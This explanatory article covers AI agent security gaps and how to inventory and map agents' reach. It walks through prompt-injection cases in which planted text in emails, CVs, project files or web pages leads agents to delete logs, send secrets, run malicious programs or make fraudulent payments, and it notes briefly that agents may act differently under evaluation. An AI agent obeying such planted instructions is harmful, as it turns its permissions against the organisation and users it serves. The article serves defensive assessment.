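# Security exposure from AI agents that standard posture assessments miss

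## How an agent changes what has to be secured

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is anything the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database query, a web request or a code interpreter. Companies use agents to sort support tickets, install software updates, handle purchasing and write code.

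Posture assessments are periodic or continuous checks of the configuration, patching, permissions and governance of an organisation's computer systems. Most of the software they cover follows instructions that its programmers fixed in advance, but an agent's behaviour depends partly on the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers. An attacker who gets an agent to read suitably worded text may be able to turn it against the organisation that deployed it, without stealing a password or exploiting a bug.

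### The parts of an agent and its loop

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it can only produce text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An ordinary program, called the runtime, runs this loop. It sends text to the model and carries out the model's requests to use tools.

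Besides the model and the tools, an agent has instructions, memory and credentials. The developer writes the instructions in plain language, describing the job, the available tools and usually some security rules. Memory is the notes the agent keeps between sessions, often in text files. Credentials are the passwords and keys the agent uses to log in to other systems. The instructions are the easiest part to overrate, because nothing outside the model enforces the security rules in them. Pirch and colleagues point out that these rules only guide the model's output and that text arriving later can override them.

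For example, a user might ask an agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime sends the model a list of messages containing the request, the instructions, any relevant memory (such as the user's location) and descriptions of the available tools. If the model responds with a call to a weather service, the runtime makes the call, adds the forecast to the list and sends the whole list back. The model may then produce a call that writes the spreadsheet. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

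The forecast goes into the same list as the developer's instructions, as would a web page, an invoice or an email. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four of the agents they tested, which were open-source programs that people run on their own machines. Their study excluded hosted coding assistants, but *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes combining trusted instructions with other data as a general requirement of current agent designs.

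### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison named it after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. If a program pastes what a visitor types on a web page directly into a query, the visitor can type SQL and the database will execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input separate from the command, so the database cannot run the input as a command.

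David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that comparing the two attacks misleads people who know web security well. The fix for SQL injection relies on the database engine handling commands and data differently. Prompt injection can't be fixed the same way, because a language model only predicts the next token in a sequence and doesn't distinguish commands from data.

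Injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker is a user who types the instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that installs security patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

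In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads, and needs no access to the agent itself. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated testing produced against its browser agent. The attack placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

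Willison wants to reserve the term "prompt injection" for attacks that mix trusted and untrusted text. When someone persuades a model to say what its maker forbids, he calls it jailbreaking. He thinks confusing the two does harm, because developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking conclude that it only embarrasses the model maker and doesn't concern them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term more broadly and counts malicious input from a user as direct prompt injection. The broader sense suits a security assessment better, because the firewall logs are gone whether the malicious input came from the user or from other untrusted text.

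Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data by labeling each piece of text with its role (developer's instruction, user's request, or tool output) and training models to give each role a different level of authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

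An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggests why. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then removed the labels from a conversation and marked all of it as user input. The classifier still identified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85% against 2% for user input, so the style of the text outweighed its label. This test used one small open model, but a related comparison on several models gave a similar result for text that is written like a user's but labelled as tool output, as can happen when an agent reads a hostile web page.

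Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might resist an injection. It might recognise the text as outside data, in which case the wording of the attack should not matter, or it might recognise the attack as similar to others from its training, in which case a new wording may get through. They think the evidence favours the second explanation for current defences. Training on more attacks does not always help, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which it left agents easier to hijack.

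Prompt injection may still be solvable. Researchers are working on ways to mark text that a model would have to respect, and on policy checks outside the model that determine which content may authorise an action. But David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection, and OpenAI, despite its commercial reasons to be more hopeful, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anyone assessing an agent today should assume that some injections will work and examine the consequences.

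### Scope, permission and reach

An agent's scope is the set of tasks its operator intends it to do, and its permission is what the surrounding systems allow it to do. The patching agent's scope was to install patches, but it had broad write access across the file system. Because the file system enforces only permission, the agent could delete the firewall logs even though doing so was outside its scope.

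A hijacked agent uses its own valid permissions to carry out an attacker's instructions, so the attacker only has to supply the wording. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," says a researcher at the security firm Ox Security in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

Security engineers knew of a related problem long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes how a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) destroyed a company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the billing file was in the same directory. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. A confused deputy is a program with high permissions that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them.

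Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. The code was correct when it was written, but became dangerous when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user who ran it and the system, and had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was a token, called a capability, that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users could then pass on only the rights they had.

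David C applies the idea to language models, arguing that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a model is "inherently confusable". The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives an example in which the deputy is a procurement agent. An attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, and it approves payments that no normal user could approve.

An agent's permissions cover what it can do directly in the systems it connects to. Its reach also includes everything it can read, change or trigger through other systems and agents. For example, an agent that can only file support tickets can reach the billing system if a second agent issues refunds based on those tickets, even though refunds won't appear on the first agent's access list.

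In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. His example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public comments that anybody may post, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them, so a malicious comment could cause an agent to publish the private code. Each of the three abilities is ordinary, and many useful agents need all of them. The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft, so it can miss attacks that make an agent send a payment or delete data.

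### What network access, code execution and outside APIs add

An agent's attack surface is every point where an attacker can give the agent input or act on it, and every tool adds more of these points. Three kinds of tool also change how much damage a successful injection can do.

Network access lets untrusted text in and lets data out. Outbound traffic, called egress, can be hard to recognise. Willison notes that any web request can carry stolen data, even one that loads an image, because the requested address can contain the data. An agent inside a company's network may also be able to contact internal machines that block connections from the internet, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can reach those machines through it.

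A fixed list of tools limits what an agent can do, but code execution removes that limit. An assessor can read the description of a tool that looks up a supplier and see the one thing it does, whereas a code interpreter runs whatever code it is given. CAISI tested this by giving an agent a command line on a simulated user's computer and planting an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An agent that follows the instruction lets the attacker run any program on that computer, which is the starting point of a conventional cyberattack. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an everyday version in which a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up, and the project's introductory file contains an instruction for AI systems to download and run a malicious program.

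An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. Through an outside API, an agent can act in somebody else's systems, for example by sending messages, ordering goods or moving money. The company's own controls no longer apply once a request leaves its systems, and the company may not be able to reverse the result. David C suggests judging the stakes by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the same tools and APIs, and considering the worst case.

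An agent can also combine these powers. An agent with a code interpreter and an open network connection can write a program to call an API that nobody listed among its tools, provided it can find a credential.

### Three agents at an invented company

A hypothetical manufacturer buys parts from several hundred suppliers and uses three agents to handle much of the paperwork. Agent A sorts the suppliers' emails and puts a summary of each request in a queue. Agent B checks each request in the queue against the company's records and prepares any payments due. Agent C makes the payments and enters them in the accounts.

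| Agent | Takes its work from | Can use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Supplier emails | The shared queue (write only) |
| B | The shared queue | The vendor database, a container for running code, the outbound web |
| C | Requests from B | The ledger and a bank API, with payments of up to $10,000 without human approval |

The container is a closed-off environment where B runs small programs, for instance to compare an invoice with an order. B takes A's output as its input, so A is the upstream agent and B is the downstream agent. B is in turn upstream of C.

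Suppose an assessor looks at the agents one at a time. Agent A seems harmless because it can only add a few lines of text to an internal queue. It cannot open the database, run code, browse the web or spend money. Agent B has more power, but its software is fully patched and it takes requests only from that queue. Agent C can spend money, but nobody can reach it from the internet, and it accepts requests only from B. These findings are all correct, but anyone can send the company an email, A will read it, and what A writes in the queue can lead B to request a $10,000 payment from C.

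## What existing assessments check and what they leave out

A company like this manufacturer probably pays for several kinds of security assessment. The usual ones check individual points on the route from a stranger's email to a payment, but don't follow the whole route.

### Six common assessments and the three agents

Suppose the manufacturer built the agents itself, rents the language model from a supplier and keeps its systems in good order. Six common assessments would probably report something like this:

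| Assessment | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | No known flaws | No known flaws in the agent or its container | No known flaws |
| Configuration check | The queue is private | The database is private, but outbound web access raises a warning | The internet cannot reach it, and its bank key is in secure storage |
| Access review | Needs to write to the queue and can do nothing else | Needs the vendor database to check requests | Needs the ledger and the bank API to make payments |
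| Penetration test | The mail server withstands attack | No way in from the internet | No way in from the internet |
| Vendor questionnaire | The model supplier encrypts data and has a plan for breaches | Same supplier, same answers | Same supplier, same answers |
| SOC 2 report | The supplier's controls worked during the audit period | Same report | Same report |

A vulnerability scanner lists the software on a machine and compares it with catalogues of known flaws, chiefly the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Agent software has flaws of this kind too. If someone publishes a bug that lets code escape from B's type of container, the next scan should find it. But A is designed to pass strangers' words on to B, so a software update won't change that.

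A configuration check compares the settings of cloud services and applications with a list of rules, for example that no database accepts connections from the public internet. The warning about B's web access is useful, but an engineer might record it as an accepted exception because B looks up suppliers' websites. The rules cover which systems may connect and how, but not the meaning of what they send each other. A's connection to the queue has the same settings whether a summary contains an order number or an attacker's instruction.

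In an access review, managers check a list of accounts to confirm that each one still needs its permissions. The list shows only direct permissions, so nothing on it connects A with the bank. Finding that connection requires a separate exercise to map each agent's reach. The list can also make a limit look tighter than it is. C's $10,000 limit applies to each payment, so it would allow 40 payments of $9,900, a total of $396,000.

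An access review also relies on each agent having its own account. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to online services, told the US government that staff often share their passwords, keys and session cookies with agents. The agent's actions then look the same as the employee's in every audit log and compliance report. If B ran on a purchasing manager's login, the review would show a purchasing manager with suitable permissions and no sign of B. The foundation calls this the most pressing security threat to agents today, though its work on digital identity gives it an interest in that ranking.

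Of the six assessments, only a penetration test involves an actual attack. The company hires specialists to break in and agrees with them beforehand on the targets and the time available. The specialists could discover the route to C if they thought to send A a malicious email. But these agreements usually list network addresses, applications and accounts, and may not mention the text that an agent reads.

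Testers also draw on catalogues of known attack techniques. Two of the best known are MITRE ATLAS and the 2025 list of risks for language models from the security organisation OWASP. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors note that both concentrate on weaknesses in the models. The catalogues may therefore omit some attacks that only work on agents. OWASP also has a newer list for agents, so this gap is probably shrinking.

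The last two assessments examine the supplier. In a vendor questionnaire, the supplier states, for example, whether it encrypts stored data and how soon it would report a breach. The supplier can answer only for its own systems, so the questionnaire leaves out the manufacturer's decision to connect a public mailbox to a queue, and the queue to a bank account.

A SOC 2 report is stronger evidence, because an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls. It always covers security, and the supplier can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The supplier writes the system description, and the accountant tests the controls that relate to it. The report often lists controls that customers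 must operate themselves. The customer is responsible for what A may pass to B, so a clean report on the supplier does not cover it.

### Why the assessments miss the same thing

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance that described the patching agent, also explains much of this pattern. The Australian centre and five partner agencies published it in May 2026 for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

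The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Agent C, which pays thousands of dollars without asking anyone, would be hard to justify under that advice. The scenarios in the guidance are invented, so they illustrate how an attack could succeed but are not evidence of how often attacks succeed.

The assessments miss the exposure partly because there may be no faulty code to find. This was also true of Hardy's compiler, but an agent is harder to assess because its behaviour can change while the company's own code stays the same. For example, the supplier may replace the model, or someone may reword the instructions. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Omar Khawaja of the data company Databricks says that AI components change constantly,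 while existing security controls are built on the assumption that what they protect stays the same.

Permissions cause trouble when a system checks them once and then keeps relying on the result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. The agent still relies on the stored decision to allow access, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check for each request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

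Checking again at every request would stop that attack, but a permission can also become more dangerous without changing. In the agencies' procurement example, the organisation reviews an agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output and trust its actions. The same could happen at the manufacturer. When the company approved B's access, B might only have compared invoices with orders for a human clerk. Once C began to act on B's requests, B could cause payments, although its entry in the access review stayed the same.

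This is why the agencies consider it insufficient to analyse components one at a time. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, and work out when each action would lead to a loss. They then look for ways that could happen.

An STPA analysis of the manufacturer might start from the loss "the company pays a fraudster". C's payment is safe if the company ordered the goods and the bank details belong to the supplier, but unsafe if the request came from a fraudster's email. The analysts would then ask what information C has to distinguish these cases, and find that it has only B's request. This is a serious weakness even though every component works as designed. The guidance does not compare STPA with other ways of assessing agents, so STPA's advantage here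 is plausible but unproven.

Repeating a test may also give a different result. The agencies explain that agents can act differently even when their prompts look identical, partly because models choose their output with some randomness and partly because the surrounding information changes. Suppose a malicious email has a 5% chance of producing a payment each time it is sent, independent of other attempts. A tester who sends it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no payment (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6), and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A criminal who sends it 100 times has a better than 99% chance of receiving at least one payment.

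The agencies say current evaluations can establish little. Results may change with minor differences in wording or between scenarios, and the tests only partly reproduce real use. Because of these gaps, evaluations can "overlook critical security issues", and the agencies think the gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. An agent may also behave differently because it is being evaluated.

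Yet the same agencies recommend regular penetration tests and exercises that target agents' behaviour. The two positions are compatible if one treats a successful attack as proof of a weakness and a failed attack as only modest evidence that there isn't one.

Finally, some agents never reach an assessor. Vendor questionnaires and requests for SOC 2 reports are usually part of procurement, but an employee can sign up for a coding agent without going through procurement. The Help Net Security article on autonomous actors covers a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, the body behind a security standard for AI agents. The briefing reports a survey in which only 21% of executives claimed complete visibility into what their agents are allowed to do, which tools they use or what data they read. The consortium has a standard to promote, and an executive's impression is a rough measure, but most of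 the executives did not claim the visibility that an access review assumes.

### An assessment of 100 agents

Independent researchers led by Eugene Neelou, a specialist in agent security, created the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) to measure how common these exposures are in agents that anyone can buy or download. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports on the second-quarter 2026 edition, which covers 100 agents in ten classes. The researchers scored each agent on its attack surface, defences and "blast radius", or how much damage it could do if something went wrong. Each score combines 5 to 10 factors.

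They found the lethal trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents, all except a general assistant and a data engineering agent. Their definition counts any ability to take outbound actions, which is somewhat broader than Willison's condition that the agent can send data out. Because almost every product has the trifecta, a buyer will learn very little by asking vendors whether theirs does, and it is more useful to ask what limits the damage.

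Coding agents and computer-use agents (which operate a computer much as a person would) had the largest attack surfaces and blast radii and the weakest defences. Every computer-use agent scored zero both for checking its output and for blocking channels through which data could leak. According to Neelou, employees also tend to adopt these products on their own, so they are among the least likely to be assessed even though they need it most.

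The 11% in the headline refers only to "Fortified Leaders", agents that combine a large attack surface with strong defences. It is not the share of all agents with good defences, because it would exclude any well-defended agent with a small attack surface. The researchers placed another 40% in a group called "Exposed Giants", which accounted for 60% of the total risk on their scale.

Of the defences that vendors claim, 83% lack independent verification, by which Neelou means evidence from public sources rather than a vendor's confidential documents. Some of these unverified defences may still work well. A vendor with an excellent sandbox, for example, may keep the evidence for it confidential.

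That is still a problem for anyone who relies on questionnaires, because the answers may repeat the same unsupported claims. The researchers found that the defences most relevant to limiting damage, such as isolating the code an agent runs, were the hardest to verify. They advise buyers to keep compliance certificates separate from scores for technical defences.

Good logging can also make an agent look safer than it is. About 37% of the agents scored well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm. An auditor who asks whether these agents keep records will get a satisfactory answer, but the records may only help explain a loss afterwards. Another 38% could complete an irreversible action before any monitoring was likely to respond.

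Help Net Security also reports that the number of CVE entries for agents is rising every quarter. The researchers think that when a class of agents has few entries, it is because few people have looked for flaws in it. A clean vulnerability scan is therefore weaker evidence of security for a new kind of agent than for a web server that specialists have studied for twenty years.

The AIRQ scores describe the conditions for an attack, but they cannot show how often an attack on a particular agent would succeed. The researchers report that an agent's ability to execute tools explains 76% of its blast radius. This figure may reflect the scoring method as much as the agents, since anyone estimating possible damage would naturally look at the tools.

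The scores also rate products, but an attacker faces a product after a customer has configured it and connected it to other things. The researchers found that builds of one platform could differ from each other more than whole classes of agents did. They recommend scoring each platform both as the vendor ships it and as the customer sets it up. Even the second score would miss the manufacturer's problem, because B could be well configured on its own and still cause C to pay a fraudster.

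### Would ordinary controls be enough?

A security manager might reply that ordinary controls, properly applied, would prevent most of this. For instance, B doesn't need the whole web, so the company could restrict it to approved addresses. Accounts departments have dealt with fraudulent invoices for decades, and careful ones call a supplier on a number they already have before changing its bank details.

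This view has good support. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems", and want organisations to manage their security within established frameworks. The attackers in the agencies' scenarios succeed largely through familiar failings, such as excessive permissions and poor separation between systems. The AIRQ results also support it, because most of the Fortified Leaders are enterprise products that inherit their defences from the underlying platform. Those defences, such as separating customers' data and assigning access by role, existed long before anyone added AI.

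Ordinary controls can reduce the damage without making the remaining exposure visible to an assessor. Least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its job requires, cannot remove C's permission to make payments. The telephone call to the supplier would help a great deal, but it is an accounting procedure, and none of the six assessments would normally test whether C follows it. A company that replaces a payments clerk with an agent may lose this safeguard without changing any setting that a configuration check covers. The agencies warn that governance designed for people does not always work well for agents.

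Nobody knows what share of attacks ordinary controls would stop. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that there are no large long-term studies yet comparing incident rates under general governance frameworks with those under more technical, agent-specific ones. Koyejo also co-founded a company that works on AI security controls, so this admission runs somewhat against his own interest.

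### Extending the frameworks

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. NIST asked industry and researchers, among other things, whether existing security frameworks need extensions for agents.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026; NIST AI 800-5) describes wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the fundamental principles and practices of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting.

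*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute review of substantive comments from more than 80 organisations and individuals, found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks rather than build new ones. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre, all took this position.

This agreement is weak evidence about what will work. Many of the commenters sell cloud services or security products, and a company that already complies with a framework has a reason to prefer it. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that several commenters want NIST to build its approach to agents' identities on their own designs, which would give them a lasting commercial advantage.

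Commenters who favoured extension did not think present controls were sufficient either. They treated indirect prompt injection as the leading threat, and several argued for at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, where ordinary code applies a fixed rule whatever the model produces. The think tanks CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time. Anthropic and Microsoft said federal incident-response rules do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

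NIST has begun to extend its frameworks, but its work on agents is moving slowly. Its main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to information systems in general. In 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. The set includes one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. NIST planned to publish drafts one use at a time, in a form that would work alongside an organisation's existing controls.

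In January, NIST (2026) released for discussion an early draft overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify and do not act through tools. The draft assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. If the agent overlays follow the same pattern, they will add to ordinary security and be of little use to a company that lacks it. In late August 2026 NIST still listed both agent overlays as proposed uses, so assessors could not yet audit agents against a finished set of NIST controls.

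Other extensions are further along. The Center for Internet Security publishes a widely used list of recommended security controls. Its *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides* announces guides that adapt these controls to language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The centre wrote the guides with two security companies and presents them as a way to protect AI systems without adopting a new framework.

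NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, which organises security work under functions such as "protect", "detect" and "respond". Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a preliminary draft that adds AI considerations to each part of the framework without replacing any of it.

Several of the six assessments need only this kind of extension. Vulnerability scans can cover the agent's runtime, connectors and third-party tools. Configuration checks can require a reason for every outbound connection an agent has, so that an engineer must justify B's access to the web instead of dismissing the warning. Access reviews work better if each agent has its own identity. The company should repeat them when another system starts to rely on an agent's output, even if the agent's permissions haven't changed.

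Customers can use questionnaires to request evidence of isolation that they can check, along with the supplier's tests after each model change. When reviewing a SOC 2 report, the customer should first check whether the supplier's description of its system mentions agents. If it doesn't, even a clean report provides no evidence about the agents.

Penetration testing needs a larger change. Testers still attack a system with permission, but they have to treat emails, documents and web pages as ways in. They must also repeat each attack enough times for failure to be meaningful evidence. Their reports should give the number of attempts and how often the attack worked, because a finding of "not vulnerable" could be based on ten attempts or a thousand.

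Some checks have little precedent in the six assessments. Help Net Security reports that the AIUC-1 briefing contrasts these checks with two AI governance frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO 42001. The frameworks call for things like risk committees and documentation, but they do not specify how to check the values an agent puts into a tool call, log prompt injections, or test whether a compromise of one agent stays contained.

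Checking values is an old practice in software, and the manufacturer could apply it to C by comparing the account number in each payment with the one in the vendor database. That would stop a payment to an account the company has never used, but not to one that an attacker had persuaded someone to add to the database. Testing containment is less familiar. An access review can examine C's permissions without considering A, but a containment test has to send A a malicious email and observe what C does.

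## Listing the agents and mapping what each can reach

To run a containment test on the manufacturer, an assessor must already know that A's summaries can influence C. That is easy to see with three agents and a table describing them, but a real company may have dozens, including some that nobody approved. The assessor has to find the agents, record each one's details, test the permissions that the documents describe, draw the connections as a graph, and follow each path to its end.

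### Finding the agents

No single record lists every agent a company uses. Invoices from model suppliers and cloud providers show which departments pay for a language model. The company's login system shows which outside applications employees have allowed to read their mail or files. Software inventories of laptops list coding agents and browser extensions, and network logs show which machines connect to model suppliers. These records overlap, so one can reveal an agent that another misses. For example, if an employee pays for an agent with a personal card, the company receives no invoice, but network logs can still show the laptop connecting to the supplier.

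The assessor should also ask employees which agents they use, and promise that an honest answer carries no penalty. Someone who expects to lose a useful tool has a reason to keep quiet about it. Asking matters most for agents that run on an employee's own password, because their logins look the same as the employee's.

A network scan can find agent software that somebody set up on a server and forgot. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source security tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent. One part of the tool sends requests to network addresses and compares the responses with 107 "fingerprints", rules that recognise a product by details such as its page title or icon. The rules cover 75 AI products, including model servers and platforms for building agents. Ordinary scanners often miss these products because their databases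 are older than the software. They also cannot easily compare AI projects' irregular version numbers, such as "b7824", with the versions in a security notice.

The scanner's findings vary in strength, and the inventory should record how strong each one is. In the best case, the scanner fetches an exposed configuration file and checks that it is genuine. More often, it matches a product's version to a published flaw. If it cannot read the version, it reports any flaw that might apply to that product, so some of these warnings will be false.

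This method finds only software that answers requests. A coding agent on a laptop may make outbound connections without accepting any, and a supplier-hosted agent isn't on the company's network. The assessor still needs the invoices and login records to find these agents.

### Recording and testing what each agent has

Each agent needs an entry with its owner, identity, credentials, tools, input sources and egress. The owner is the person who can change the agent or switch it off. The identity is the account the agent uses in other systems. The credentials should include every password, key and session cookie the agent could use, even those nobody meant it to have. The assessor should also record who can write to each input source.

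Documents describe what somebody intended or once configured, so the assessor should test each permission. The most direct way is to log in with the agent's credentials, from the machine where the agent runs, and try actions such as changing a dummy record or sending one cent between two of the company's own accounts. Asking the agent to do these things is a poor substitute, because the model may refuse even when it has the permission, and an attacker who words the request better could still use it.

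Yang and colleagues plant a string of text to test whether someone can make an agent fetch an address of their choosing, and they record a finding only if the string appears in the agent's reply. A tester can check outbound access similarly by putting a random string on an outside web page and requesting that page from the agent's machine. If the string comes back, the connection is open, even if the settings file lists it as blocked. A failed request is weaker evidence, since it rules out only one address and one type of connection.

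For Agent B, the result might look like this:

| Entry | In the documents | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Purchasing manager | The same person, who did not know that C acts on B's requests |
| Identity | Its own account | Its own account |
| Credentials | A key to the vendor database | The same key, which can read records but not change them |
| Tools | Database lookup, code container, web requests | The same three, plus requests to C |
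| Input sources | The shared queue | The queue and every web page that B opens |
| Egress | Suppliers' websites | Any address on the web |

The last two rows matter most. B's web tool was on the list from the start, but the documents described it only as a way for B to look things up, not as an input source or an open path for data to leave.

### Matching the method to the layer

Yang and colleagues argue that no single method can assess a whole agent, because different faults need different evidence. They divide the attack surface into four layers and recommend, for each, the method that uses the fewest resources while still producing the right evidence.

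The infrastructure layer consists of the servers and control panels around the agent. Fixed rules work well there because a known product with a known flaw gives a recognisable response. The next layer is the agent's tools, including "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend the agent. A language model checks whether each tool's code matches its description. It can detect, for instance, that a skill for formatting text also reads saved passwords, though the same access might be reasonable in a skill that manages configuration files.

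Assessing the agent's behaviour requires a live test, in which a second agent converses with the target and tries to make it leak data, misuse its tools, obey a hidden instruction or exceed a user's authority. Testing the language model itself means measuring how often it complies with harmful prompts. AI-Infra-Guard can draw on about 7,200 such prompts, disguise them in various ways, and use another model to judge whether the target complies.

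For the infrastructure rules, Yang and colleagues give counts, which they say describe scope rather than effectiveness. They did test the skill scanner, which sorts skills into normal, suspicious and malicious without running them. They ran it with nine language models on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark they built from skills in public marketplaces. Depending on the model, the scanner caught between 95% and 99.7% of the skills it should have flagged and wrongly flagged between 1% and 19% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, with 99.7% caught and 6.6% wrongly flagged.

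These are good results, but they come from the developers' own benchmark. SkillTrustBench has 5,520 cases, yet the published rates are consistent with a test on only 556 of them, of which 390 should have been flagged. A company's own collection probably contains a much smaller share of harmful skills. If 4 of its 200 skills were harmful, a scanner with the Opus 4.6 rates would probably flag all 4, along with about 13 harmless ones. Someone would have to examine 17 skills to find the 4, instead of all 200.

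Matching methods to layers helps fill in the inventory, but none of the four methods connects the entries, because each starts from a single target, such as a server, skill or agent.

### Why code execution is a special case

The tool list is a poor guide to what an agent with a code interpreter and network access can reach, because the interpreter can run any program. The agent can reach every system that the machine or container running the code can contact, and everything that the credentials on it can open.

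Goel (2026), who works at Microsoft, calls this inherited power "ambient authority" in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*. The paper describes an agent by its model, its tools, the environment where the tools run, and the authority available there. In one example, a coding agent needs a command line to run tests, and its container also holds API keys in environment variables, which programs running there can read. A malicious line in the project's documentation could lead the agent to run a command that sends those keys to an attacker.

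Goel tested four risks of this kind on an agent with five tools and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model, running each scenario ten times without defences. In one scenario, the agent used the command line in 40% of runs, although the job needed only file tools. In another, it followed instructions planted in project files in 90% of runs. All runs were unsafe in the other two scenarios, which involved secrets in environment variables and a script that sent secrets out.

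Ten runs are too few to give a precise rate, since four unsafe runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Goel also designed the scenarios to bring out these risks, so the results are weak evidence of how often they arise in ordinary use. The results are still a good reason not to leave a credential on a host and hope the agent won't touch it.

Pipelines, the programs software teams use to test new code and install it on live systems, can extend an agent's reach further. Goel points out that a pipeline may have much stronger credentials than the agent that starts it. Suppose the engineer who maintains B has a coding agent on a laptop. The laptop has a saved login for the repository that holds B's instructions, and a pipeline installs every change to them. The coding agent can then rewrite B's instructions and, through B, request payments from C, even though its own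 tool list includes only files and a command line.

To map what a code-running agent can reach, the assessor should work from inside the agent's host. The assessor first lists the credentials in environment variables, configuration files and saved logins. The host may be able to obtain more, since many cloud machines can request temporary keys from an internal address. The assessor then tries to connect to other systems, inside and outside the company, and records each one that responds. If a credential gives access to another machine, the assessor repeats the search there until nothing new turns up.

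Suppose these tests show that B's container holds only the key to the vendor database and can contact only that database and the web. B's own list then stays at three resources: the database, the container and the web.

### Drawing the graph and calculating reach

The map is a directed graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows, called edges. The nodes are the agents and the resources they use, such as queues, databases and outside services. Each edge points in the direction that influence can travel:

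- "Can write to" runs from an agent to something it can change.
- "Can call" runs from an agent to a tool, service or other agent that it can use.
- "Is read by" runs from a resource to an agent that takes input from it.

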